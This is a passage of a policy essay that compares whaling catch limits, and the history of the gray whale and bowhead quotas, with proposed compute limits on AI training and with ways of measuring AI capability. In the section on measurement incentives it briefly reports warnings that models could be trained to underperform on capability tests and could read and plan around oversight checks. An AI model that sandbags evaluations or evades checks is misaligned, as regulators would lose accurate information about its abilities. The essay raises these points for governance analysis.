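The IWC's Scientific Committee holds an Implementation Review about every six years, rather than after each new count, to check whether new findings about a stock still fall within the range of conditions that the simulations covered. If they do, the algorithm stays in use. The committee can also call a special review if something worrying turns up sooner. It did so for gray whales in 2010, right after finishing a regular review, because a new genetic study suggested that the small group feeding off the Pacific Northwest was distinct, and the Makah hunt could have harmed that group disproportionately.

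The last regular gray whale review was in 2020. Its simulations included one die-off at a random time in every 50 years, about as severe as that of 1999/2000. A worse die-off had already begun in 2019 and lasted into 2023, and scientists suspect another occurred in the late 1980s.

Jonathan Scordino, who works for the Makah tribe's fisheries department, and 14 other scientists wrote the 2024 update to decide whether this called for a special review. They reviewed the evidence on whale numbers, calves, strandings, hunting and accidental deaths, and found that only the die-offs were outside the tested range. They decided to wait for the regular review in 2026 based on preliminary simulations with two die-offs every 50 years, one lasting two years and one lasting four. They added that the estimates for 2022/23 and 2023/24, which they had not yet used, could change their assessment.

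They also cite a population model that shows a smaller decline. The raw survey estimates fell by 37% between 2015/16 and 2021/22. In the model, which also uses data on calves, strandings and the whales' body condition, the population fell by 24% between 2018 and 2023. For the suspected die-off around 1990, the surveys suggest a fall of more than 40%, compared with 19% in the model.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the IWC's member governments extended the limit in September 2024 after hearing about both the die-off and the finding that the current limits do no harm.

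The 2026 review is under way or finished, but no result appears to be public yet. Groups of the Scientific Committee met in Cambridge in November 2025 to discuss gray whale numbers and status, according to the International Whaling Commission (2025). The full committee was due to meet in Bled, Slovenia, from 27 April to 9 May 2026.

### The case for a steady limit, and the case against

The strongest reason to leave the limit unchanged is that the hunt is small compared with what the population can sustain. The hunt also explains little of the decline. Chukotkan hunters struck an average of 126 whales a year from 2018 to 2022. At that rate, nine years of hunting would account for about 8% of the population's fall from 27,270 to 12,890, even if every struck whale died. Scordino and colleagues consider a shortage of food in the Arctic the leading explanation for the die-off.

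A changing limit would also create uncertainty for the hunters. In 2002 the IWC at first failed to renew the bowhead quota, and Alaskan communities did not know for several months whether they could hunt legally, according to Alaska Public Media's *Reactions from Utqiagvik on a whaling quota rule change* (2018). The whalers got their quota later at a special meeting, but the experience led Alaskans to push for automatic renewal. If the gray whale limit had followed the surveys, hunters in Chukotka could have faced similar uncertainty almost every year, partly because of counting errors.

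But the evidence that the algorithm can cope with larger die-offs was preliminary when the IWC relied on it. Scordino and colleagues write that scientists still need to test such die-offs in combination with other problems, such as slower breeding. They also warn that the Arctic may support fewer gray whales in future. Research presented at the Marine Mammal Commission symposium in September 2026 found that the food energy available from the main group of small crustaceans in the Chirikov Basin, a major feeding area, fell by 91% between 1984 and 2010. Past recoveries are weaker evidence of future ones if the whales no longer have the same food supply.

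The die-off may not be over either. The Daily World's *West Coast gray whale estimate shows increase* (2026) notes that the latest estimate rose even though many dead gray whales washed up in Washington State in spring and summer 2026. In another abstract from the symposium, John Calambokidis and colleagues treat the deaths in Washington since 2019 as one long event and see no sign of recovery.

In November 2026 three conservation groups sued the US government for missing its deadline to respond to a petition for endangered species protection, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Delay in Protecting Imperiled Gray Whales* (2026). If the government listed the gray whales as endangered and used a recovery factor of 0.1, potential biological removal would drop to about 52 whales a year, far below the IWC's 140. That would not bind the IWC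 or Russia, but it shows that a judgement about the whales' status can matter more than whether the count is good or bad.

For this hunt, the case for keeping the limit steady seems stronger, mainly because the limit is so far below the danger level. The case would be much weaker for a hunt of 450 whales a year, which would be above potential biological removal in 2024/25 and below it in 2025/26. Managers would then need to know which count was right. An AI rule based on rough measurements would likewise be easier to defend if it set the limit well below the level considered dangerous.

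The procedure for responding to bad news is harder to defend. The Scientific Committee's next formal advice on renewal is not due until 2030. A special review could come sooner, but only if the committee decided the evidence was worrying enough, and a lower limit would then normally need a three-quarters vote. When the IWC adopted automatic renewal, a representative of the conservation organisation WWF complained that the IWC had not established how it would deal with concerns that arose later, according to an AFP report carried by Digital Journal.

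## The zero quota for bowhead whales in 1977 and how it ended

In June 1977 the IWC banned the Alaskan subsistence hunt for bowhead whales, largely because of two seasons of counts that turned out to be much too low. In December it allowed a small hunt again, before anyone had produced a better count.

### A growing hunt and a low count

Commercial whalers killed more than 19,000 bowheads in these waters between 1848 and 1915. The 1946 treaty protected the remaining whales from commercial hunting but exempted indigenous hunters and set no limit on their catch. By then these hunters used two weapons that American whalers had introduced, the darting gun and the shoulder gun, which fire small bombs into the whale.

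The hunt grew in the 1970s, as Tillman (1980), in *A Scientific Perspective of the Bowhead Whale Problem*, describes. Hunters landed 10 whales a year on average from 1945 to 1969, and 30 a year from 1970 to 1977. Oil development and a land-claims settlement in 1971 had apparently given more captains the money to equip a crew. The three largest whaling villages had 45 crews in 1973 and 58 in 1977. Many of the new captains were inexperienced, and the crews lost more and more whales:

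| Year | Landed | Struck and lost | Total struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 37 | 10 | 47 |
| 1974 | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| 1975 | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| 1976 | 48 | 43 | 91 |
| 1977 | 29 | 82 | 111 |

The counts of lost whales come from interviews with whaling captains, some of whom may have reported too few. Nobody knows how many of the lost whales died.

The Scientific Committee had complained since 1972 that the United States provided no data on the population or the catch. In 1976 the IWC asked for steps to limit the hunt and reduce the losses, but the losses nearly doubled the next year.

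The first census results arrived at the same time. Observers on the ice counted 352 whales in 1976 and 327 in 1977, which scientists raised to 762 and 715 to allow for the hours when no one was watching. They knew these figures were too low, because some whales might pass underwater, outside the survey period or through leads further from shore. The committee therefore put the population at 600 to 2,000, with a best estimate of 1,300. Catch records suggested there had been 11,700 to 18,000 bowheads before commercial whaling, so 7% to 11% seemed to be left.

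The 111 strikes of 1977 equaled 8.5% of the estimated population of 1,300, about twice the fastest rate at which bowhead populations are thought to grow. If most of the struck whales died, the hunt was shrinking the population quickly. The committee advised that the hunt "must cease", and the IWC removed the exemption. No country voted against the removal, and the United States abstained.

### Whether to object

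A change in the Schedule does not bind a member government that objects within 90 days. The United States had until 24 October 1977 to object.

The Department of the Interior wanted to object to the zero quota. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1977), the department argued that the government had a legal duty to protect Native Americans' interests. It also pointed out that commercial whalers had caused the bowhead's decline, and that American scientists thought the population could withstand some hunting. It proposed combining an objection with rules that the Native whalers would enforce themselves.

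The State Department opposed an American objection to the zero quota. For years the United States had pressed other governments to accept the Scientific Committee's advice even when it hurt their own whalers, and no country had objected to an IWC quota since 1973. Patsy Mink, the assistant secretary of state responsible, warned that other countries would see an American objection as hypocrisy and might start objecting too. The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling on the dispute, *Adams v. Vance* (1977), quotes her at length.

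Other governments were already annoyed with the United States. The Danish commissioner had complained at the June meeting that Greenlanders, who had taken one bowhead in five years, would lose even that because the United States had failed to control its own hunt. His statement appears in *Hopson v. Kreps* (US District Court for the District of Alaska, 1979).

On 20 October Secretary of State Cyrus Vance decided not to object and to ask the IWC to reconsider in December. The whalers sued the next day, and a district judge ordered Vance to object. The appeals court cancelled the order on 24 October. Its judges thought that an objection could harm American diplomacy even if the government later withdrew it, and that the whalers would lose little before the spring.

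In 1978 the whalers sued again. The treaty covers "whale catchers", which it defines as ships, and the whalers argued that this definition excluded their small boats. The court in Alaska dismissed the case because it involved foreign policy. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980) and sent the case back.

### Twelve whales instead of none

On 1 September 1977, whaling captains from Alaska's Iñupiat and Yupik communities founded the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission to challenge the ban, according to NiCHE's *Bowhead Whaling Bans, Environmental Activism, and Adaptation Among Iñupiat Peoples in Alaska*. Whalers also helped the government draft a proposal for the IWC's special December meeting on sperm whales. The proposal would limit both strikes and landings and promised much more research.

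The Scientific Committee repeated that the hunt should stop on biological grounds. But it recognised that the IWC might also want to consider cultural and subsistence needs, on which the committee had no expertise. The IWC then set a 1978 limit of 12 whales landed or 18 struck, whichever came first.

The zero quota lasted less than six months and never applied to a spring hunt, the main one of the year. NiCHE attributes widespread food shortages and extreme stress among the Iñupiat to the ban. Much of the shortage must have come from the low limit that replaced the ban, since hunters had landed 48 whales in 1976 and could land only 12 in 1978.

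The new whaling commission required crews to attach a line and float to a whale before shooting it with a shoulder gun. According to NOAA's *A Special Report to the International Whaling Commission* (1978), crews landed 10 whales and lost five in spring 1978, a loss rate of 33%, compared with about 75% in 1977.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because 1977 was an unusually bad year. From 1974 to 1977, hunters lost 62% of the whales they struck. NOAA Fisheries later put the loss rate at about 50% for 1978 and an average of about 35% for 1998–2007. So hunters lost a smaller share of the whales they struck, but the change took decades.

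The IWC soon raised the limit, to 14 landed or 20 struck for 1978 and then to 18 landed or 27 struck for 1979.

### Whales under the ice

In 1976 and 1977, fog, unstable ice and closed leads repeatedly interrupted the census, and NOAA could afford only one camp at Barrow, as Utqiaġvik was then called. Officials thought the whales stopped migrating when the leads closed, according to the North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*. If so, the observers would miss few whales when they had no open water to watch.

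Iñupiat hunters knew that bowheads can keep travelling when a lead closes, because the whales can break the ice with the tops of their skulls to breathe. Harry Brower Sr., a senior whaling captain, told the biologists that "there are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting". Scientists at first dismissed such claims, according to NiCHE.

NOAA had more money in 1978 and set up two camps of eight people each to watch day and night. At the end of April the lead partly closed near the main camp but stayed open further south, where whalers counted 344 whales in 67 hours. Those hours made up 7% of the census's watching time but accounted for a fifth of its whales. Nobody was watching from the scientists' own camps on those days, which turned out to be some of the busiest of the migration.

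The new estimate was 2,264 whales, with a range of 1,783 to 2,865. NOAA got the range by combining low and high assumptions about how many whales the observers had missed or counted twice, so it is not a 95% interval.

NOAA also checked the count from the air. In 19 sessions when both teams watched the same water, the aircraft crew counted 93 whales, while the corrected count from the ice was 83.5. The crew also searched leads further from shore and found no whales. NOAA concluded that nearly all the whales had passed within sight of the camps.

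But people in an aircraft can't see whales under ice either. NOAA's report mentioned that both methods might be biased in the same direction, and they were. Because both missed whales under the ice, their close agreement didn't show that the estimates were accurate.

Hydrophones resolved the question in the 1980s by tracking whales as far as 20 km from the ice edge. Zeh and Punt (2005), in *Updated 1978-2001 abundance estimates and their correlations*, estimate that on average 70% of the whales pass within the observers' range of about 4 km.

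Allowing for the other 30% of whales, which passed beyond the observers' view, would raise the 1978 estimate from 2,264 to about 3,230. Zeh and Punt's figure for that year is 4,765. The rest of the difference presumably comes from better allowances for whales that observers missed at close range or that passed when nobody was watching.

### Better counting and real growth

Zeh and Punt re-estimated the population for all 11 successful census years with a single method:

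| Year | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 4,765 | 2,660–8,550 |
| 1980 | 3,885 | 2,020–7,470 |
| 1981 | 4,467 | 2,640–7,560 |
| 1982 | 7,395 | 4,310–12,690 |
| 1983 | 6,573 | 3,410–12,680 |
| 1985 | 5,762 | 3,540–9,390 |
| 1986 | 8,917 | 5,880–13,530 |
| 1987 | 5,298 | 2,840–9,900 |
| 1988 | 6,928 | 5,480–8,760 |
| 1993 | 8,167 | 7,100–9,400 |
| 2001 | 10,545 | 8,200–13,500 |

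The intervals for 1993 and 2001 come from Zeh and Punt. The others are calculated from the margins of error NOAA Fisheries gives for the same estimates.

The bowhead population estimate rose about eightfold, from 1,300 whales estimated in 1977 to 10,545 estimated for 2001. Population growth alone would have required an increase of about 9% a year, more than twice the theoretical maximum rate. Most of the increase came from better counting, which multiplied the starting figure by about 3.7, from 1,300 to 4,765, if one ignores the year between those two estimates. The population then grew by a factor of about 2.2, to 10,545.

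The growth rate over the whole period was 3.4% a year, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 5%. Because the scientists used the same method throughout, improvements in counting should not have created this trend. However, there were no data in 1978 on what share of whales passed out of sight, so Zeh and Punt inferred that share from later years, and the early estimates depend on that assumption.

It took a decade of counts to establish that the population was growing at all. In *Rate of Increase, 1978–1988, of Bowhead Whales, Balaena mysticetus*, Zeh, George and colleagues estimated growth of 3.1% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 6.2%, which barely excludes zero growth.

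### Was the zero a mistake?

The committee's count of 600 to 2,000 whales was too low. That whole range is below the 95% interval that scientists now give for 1978. If there were about 4,765 whales, the 111 strikes of 1977 amounted to 2.3% of the population, not 8.5%. Even if every struck whale had died, the population might still have grown.

The hunters also suffered from an error that they had pointed out themselves. What they said was easy to discount because they had an interest in a higher estimate, but they were right. The hydrophones provided evidence that did not depend on trusting either side. AI developers would be in a similar position to the hunters if a regulator limited training because of a test result. They would know things about their models that the regulator didn't, and they would benefit if the regulator believed that the test exaggerated the danger.

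However, a correct count would not have justified an unlimited hunt. At 4,765 whales, the population was 26% to 41% of the committee's estimates of its original size. The commercial rule of the time set the catch limit at zero for populations below 54% of their original size.

The American formula for potential biological removal, which came later, gives a limit of about 37 deaths a year when applied to the corrected 1978 estimate with the recovery factor of 0.5 that NOAA Fisheries later used for bowheads. With 0.1, the default for an endangered species, the limit is about seven. The 1977 hunt landed 29 whales, so it would have exceeded even the higher limit if at least nine of the 82 lost whales died.

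Strikes had also more than doubled in two years, and an IWC request to restrain the hunt had just failed. The doubts about the hunt were therefore reasonable, though the committee was far too confident in its count.

The ban also had useful effects. Tillman calls the research that followed the most ambitious American programme ever devoted to a single species of large whale. The whalers organised, changed their methods and joined the census, which their commission took over in 1981. Some of this might have happened anyway. NOAA had monitored the hunt since 1973 and started the census in 1976, and the US government had proposed its own regulations two weeks before the IWC voted. But the improvements came much faster after the ban, when the hunters and the government urgently needed better data.

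A small quota with a strict count of strikes would probably have been the better decision in June 1977. It would have protected the whales almost as well as a complete ban, and the hunters would have kept some of their food supply. The IWC chose this six months later. However, it could not have known whether the United States would have offered as much research and control without the threat of a zero quota.

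### The commercial zero that stayed

The IWC adopted the zero limits for commercial whaling in 1982 for similar reasons. *Whither Whaling?*, an editorial from 1992, cites problems with management and uncertainty about the stocks. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, according to *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995). The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast for or against it, so it passed with one to spare.

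The deadline for reviewing the ban passed in 1990. By the early 1990s the Scientific Committee had its new catch formula and had found that minke whales could sustain some commercial hunting, but the IWC still did not act. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993, and Japan's commissioner complained that "religious arguments" had no place in whale management.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted the formula in 1994, but its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) ruled out using it until a complete management scheme, including inspection and observers, was part of the Schedule. The inspection system was still unfinished five years later, according to the IWC's *Annual Report 1999* (1999).

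Kenny reported in *Whaling moratorium threatened* that a narrow majority of member governments declared the ban "no longer necessary" in 2006. The ban stayed in place because a simple majority cannot amend the Schedule.

Antigua and Barbuda made the proposal at Hobart in 2026, with support from Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. It called for talks on the "sustainable use" of whales, Mongabay reported. Even if it had passed, ending the ban would have required a separate three-quarters vote. If all 89 members vote, 23 can block an end to the ban.

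### Why one zero ended and the other did not

The voting rule alone cannot explain why the bowhead ban ended and the commercial ban did not, because the bowhead limit of December 1977 also needed three quarters of the votes. Better data cannot explain it either. The bowhead ban ended before the new census, and the commercial ban stayed in place despite a new formula and a favourable assessment of at least one species.

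The outcome depended more on whether enough governments wanted whaling to continue in some form. The IWC had always allowed subsistence hunting, and the bowhead hunt was small. The United States, one of the strongest supporters of whale conservation, asked for the change and had kept other governments' goodwill by not objecting to the zero quota. It also offered measures that it could largely carry out itself, such as research and a limit on strikes. Governments that wanted commercial whaling needed other members to approve an inspection scheme. Some of those members opposed all commercial hunting regardless of the number of whales, so better evidence could not win them over.

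The wording of the ban then gave these opponents the advantage, because it required a review by 1990 but no new vote to keep the zero limit in force. If the ban had been set to expire in 1990 unless three quarters of the members renewed it, its supporters would have had to find the votes. Subsistence limits did expire this way until 2018, so the IWC's initial failure to renew the bowhead quota in 2002 put later hunts at risk.

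A ban on AI training runs above a certain size would involve the same choice. A ban that stayed until a large majority voted to lift it could outlast the doubts that justified it. If it expired on a fixed date, developers could wait for that date and would have less reason to help find out whether larger runs were safe. Governments could instead agree in advance what evidence would end the ban. But that would work only if developers could produce the evidence, an independent body could judge it, and the ban could then end without another vote that opponents could block.

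## What corresponds to the whales, the catch and the danger in AI

Most parts of the whale system have a rough counterpart in AI, though some of the counterparts exist only as proposals.

| Whaling | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Population: the number of whales | What the most capable models can do | Yes, but it has no natural unit |
| Growth: births minus natural deaths | The yearly rise in capability | Yes, with no known maximum |
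| Catch: whales struck | Training compute used | Yes, and developers can measure it |
| Safe level: 54% of the original population in the commercial rule | The capability at which a model becomes too dangerous | Only as thresholds that developers set for themselves |
| Survey: a count that outside scientists accept | A capability estimate | Many tests, but none that governments have agreed to use for a limit |
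| Rule: a formula that turns counts into a catch limit | A formula that turns capability estimates into a compute limit | Only in proposals |
| Zero: the point at which hunting stops | The point at which new training stops | Only in proposals |

The catch has the closest counterpart in AI, which is training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring training compute, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. It also warns against using compute as the only threshold, because compute predicts risk poorly. A strike limit can count all whales equally, but two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities.

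The safe level is harder to match to something in AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written into their safety policies. A model that reaches one of them triggers extra precautions in the form of stronger security and tighter controls on its use. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also leaves much to the companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, its signatories promise to specify which risks they would accept and then to decide whether to proceed, much as if each whaling fleet chose its own minimum whale population.

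The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes the closest equivalent to a catch limit rule. Auditors would measure the capability of companies' models, including unreleased ones. Based on the results, the government would adjust how much compute companies may use to make models more capable.

### A zero limit works differently

A whale quota limits what people take from something worth keeping. A compute limit restricts what developers add to something that may become dangerous. As rough sums, the two look like this:

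- whales next year = whales now + births − natural deaths − catch
- capability next year = capability now + gains from new training + gains from better methods and tools

If the catch is zero, the whale population can grow, which is the purpose of the limit. AI capability can also rise through the last term when there is no new training, because existing models and published methods remain, but a limit on training is not meant to increase capability.

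The bowheads show how well this can work for whales, even with a small hunt. Commercial whaling cut the population from somewhere between 10,400 and 23,000 to under 3,000, and NOAA Fisheries put it at 15,229 in 2019. Around 1980, Breiwick, Mitchell and Chapman, in *Estimated Initial Population Size of the Bering Sea Stock of Bowhead Whale*, calculated that 2,700 bowheads would need at least 40 years to reach 9,000 if hunters killed 25 a year. Later counts suggest the population passed 9,000 in the late 1990s, after about 20 years. The forecast was too pessimistic mainly because it started from too few whales. Even at the 3.7% annual growth observed from 1978 to 2011, 2,700 whales would have needed about 33 years.

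AI systems can keep improving substantially without new training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Users can let a model do more computing for each answer, which allowed a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They can also give a model tools. Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, became the first of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Governments might add classified data or special equipment, whose effects the developer can't easily test in advance.

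Proposals for stopping large training runs therefore have to cover more than training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above a fixed size and leave existing AI in use. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise the runs still allowed would produce ever more capable models. A strike limit needs no such addition, because a limit of 67 allows the same number of strikes whatever weapon the hunters use.

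### Which end of the estimate is cautious

A cautious whale manager uses the low end of the population estimate, as the American formula does. For bowheads, using 13,263 whales instead of 15,229 lowers the formula's result from 152 deaths a year to 133.

A cautious AI regulator has to assume that a model can do more than the tests have shown. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, builds this assumption into a template for company safety policies. Under the template, companies use the best available techniques to draw out a model's abilities, so that testers don't underestimate them, and then add safety margins. Goemans and colleagues think the true upper limit of a model's abilities is increasingly hard to determine. They write that developers are starting to ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. That question is easier to answer,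 but the answer is reliable only if developers guess correctly who will try.

The most natural mistake in both whale counts and AI capability tests is to miss something, which tends to make whale quotas cautious without anyone planning it but makes limits on AI too loose. When observers miss whales, the quota comes out too low, which is bad for the hunters but protects the population, as in 1977. When testers miss abilities, the model looks safer than it is, so the limit comes out too high.

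AI companies would also have more influence over the measurement than Alaskan whale hunters did. The hunters wanted a high count but could not change how many whales swam past the observers. AI companies would want a low capability estimate, and the AI Futures Project warns that they might train their models to do badly on the relevant tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on oversight of the leading AI companies, says that an AI system may itself be able to read the check and plan around it.

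If the tests are vague, a regulator that uses the high end will sometimes stop a harmless training run, and the public will lose whatever benefits the model would have brought.

### Errors that can and cannot be undone

A whale population can usually recover from a mistaken quota if someone notices the mistake in time. Even if all 402 strikes in the current bowhead limit, excluding those carried forward, were too many, the loss would be under 3% of the 2019 population and less than one year's growth at the 1978–2011 rate. Severe overhunting is harder to recover from. Two other bowhead populations, in the Sea of Okhotsk and off Spitsbergen, number only a few hundred whales each.

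In AI, a developer's ability to withdraw a model depends largely on how it releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model, although it can't undo harm already done. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copies. Theft of the weights creates the same problem. Keeping the strongest models closed may only delay it, because openly available models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

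The IWC can wait until the next survey, or even the one after that, to correct a limit. An AI limit has to take effect before a dangerous model exists, or at the latest before its weights leave the company. *Who Can Say No?* finds a similar weakness in the other precedents it examines, which were designed for slower, mostly reversible risks.

### Carbon permits

Carbon markets are a closer precedent than whaling quotas in one respect, because, like compute limits, they restrict additions to something harmful. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, and ending emissions does not remove what is already there.

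*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes tradable permits for training compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute for a period. Developers would need permits for each run's compute, scaled by a multiplier that independent evaluators set according to the risk. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, and for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a multiplier of 2. Developers could therefore save money by making their models safer, and could sell any spare permits.

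Christoph cites the European Union's carbon market, which started badly because regulators issued too many permits. They later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%. But although trading systems cover about a quarter of the world's emissions, steep cuts have not followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade*. Christoph also concedes that "compute is not harm", that developers might split large runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to watch private companies.

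A more serious weakness in the analogy is that efficiency gains can undermine a compute cap. A developer that learns to get more capability from each operation can stay under the cap and still exceed the capability the regulator meant to allow, whereas a steelworks that learns to make more steel per tonne of carbon dioxide does the climate no extra harm.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a cap to encourage efficiency. Their scheme mainly covers the computing used to run models, and it aims to save energy and help smaller companies compete. As evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency, they point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips but matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Greater efficiency serves their aims, but the example also suggests that a cap meant to slow the growth of capability would push developers towards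 methods that weaken it.

### Controls on uranium

Nuclear controls are a much more common comparison for limits on AI than whaling quotas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), among the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI.

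*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the agency accounts for all the nuclear material in a country and uses seals, cameras and inspections to back up the records. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips in a similar way, from the factory to the data centre. They compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because a single company controls some steps in their production, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

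The nuclear system also started small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and AI is developing faster than the nuclear system did.

Sastry and colleagues admit other limits. Border guards can't detect chips the way they detect uranium, because chips aren't radioactive. And someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training, whereas a bomb builder with a design still needs the material.

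*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI capabilities have no equivalent to the nuclear material that inspectors can measure, so an "IAEA for AI" might copy the institution without the knowledge it depends on. Counting chips would avoid part of this problem, but governments still would not know how much training is too much. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model.

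Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, since it may show what not to copy. On that view, there is no need to choose a single precedent. Uranium controls offer methods for checking compute, and carbon markets offer ways to divide it. Whaling is the most useful precedent for setting a limit when the safe amount is unknown and the measurements are poor, because the IWC's scientists designed their formulas for that situation.

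### Turning the whale rule around

Three features of those formulas still make sense when a high number means danger. One is that governments agree on the rule before they see the measurement, so nobody can pick a formula to suit the result. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) takes a similar idea from banking, where riskier assets automatically require a bank to hold more capital. In Mehta's scheme, faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

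A limit on AI training would also need a margin for error, but it would have to use the high end of the capability estimate, whereas the whaling formula leans toward the low end of the estimate of whale numbers. Suppose 100 on a capability scale is considered dangerous, and a rule allows training in proportion to a model's distance from 100. A model scores 80, with a 95% interval from 70 to 90. The central estimate leaves a distance of 20, but the rule would use the cautious figure of 90, which leaves 10 and halves the allowance. If the test were less precise and the interval ran from 60 to 100, the allowance would be zero. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for better tests, much as more precise surveys lead to higher quotas under the commercial whaling formula.

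The third feature is a fixed point at which the limit becomes zero, and in AI this point has to come earlier. The commercial whaling formula stops the hunt at 54% of the original population, far from extinction, and the population then normally recovers. AI capability would keep rising towards the danger level after training stopped, because methods and tools would still improve. If these improvements add 3 points a year and governments want five years to prepare, training has to stop 15 points early, when the cautious estimate reaches 85. The model in the example, at 90, would already be past that point.

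Lifting a zero limit is even harder. Surveys can show that a whale population has recovered, but a model's score is unlikely to fall back below 85, so a ban that depended on capability alone might never end. Governments could lift it only by raising the danger level, if evidence showed that developers had learned to control more capable models. They would need a second measurement, of how well the safeguards work, which has no equivalent in the whale system.

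## How precisely AI capability can be measured

A compute limit that depends on capability requires a way to measure capability. The two best-known measures are METR's time horizon, which expresses capability in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Both show models improving quickly. For a single model, both are much less precise than a whale count, and some of their errors overstate capability while others understate it.

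### Hours of human work

METR measures a model's time horizon in four steps, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can grade as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task.
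3. The AI model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that describes how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, 48-hour tasks about 30% of the time, and tasks of an hour and ten minutes about 80% of the time. Measuring the time horizon at 80% success instead of 50% would therefore make it about ten times shorter.

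The hours describe how difficult a task is, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The horizon is also not a sharp boundary. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To calculate the 95% interval, METR draws thousands of random samples from its own tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each sample and measures how much the result varies. The intervals are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, and Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives those for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

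| Measurement | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray whales, 2025/26 | 17,750 | 15,930–20,530 | 1.3 |
| Bowheads, 2019 ice census | 12,505 | 7,994–19,560 | 2.4 |
| Time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min–20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 12 |

The AI intervals are far wider than even the interval from the failed bowhead census of 2019. But AI capability also changes much faster than a whale population, and relative to the speed of change, METR's estimate is more precise than the gray whale estimate. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025. At that pace, a twelvefold increase takes about 16 months. Gray whales growing at their maximum rate would need more than four years to get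 from the bottom of their interval to the top.

That does little to help a regulator, because several generations of models come out in 16 months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and their intervals overlap from 5.3 to 20.4 hours.

### When the hard tasks run out

Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. In March, METR (2026) reviewed its own sources of error. It had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval, 66 hours, is therefore more than twice the length of the longest task. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any statistical choice, and estimates that it often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction.

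Long tasks are also hard to time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they seem, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

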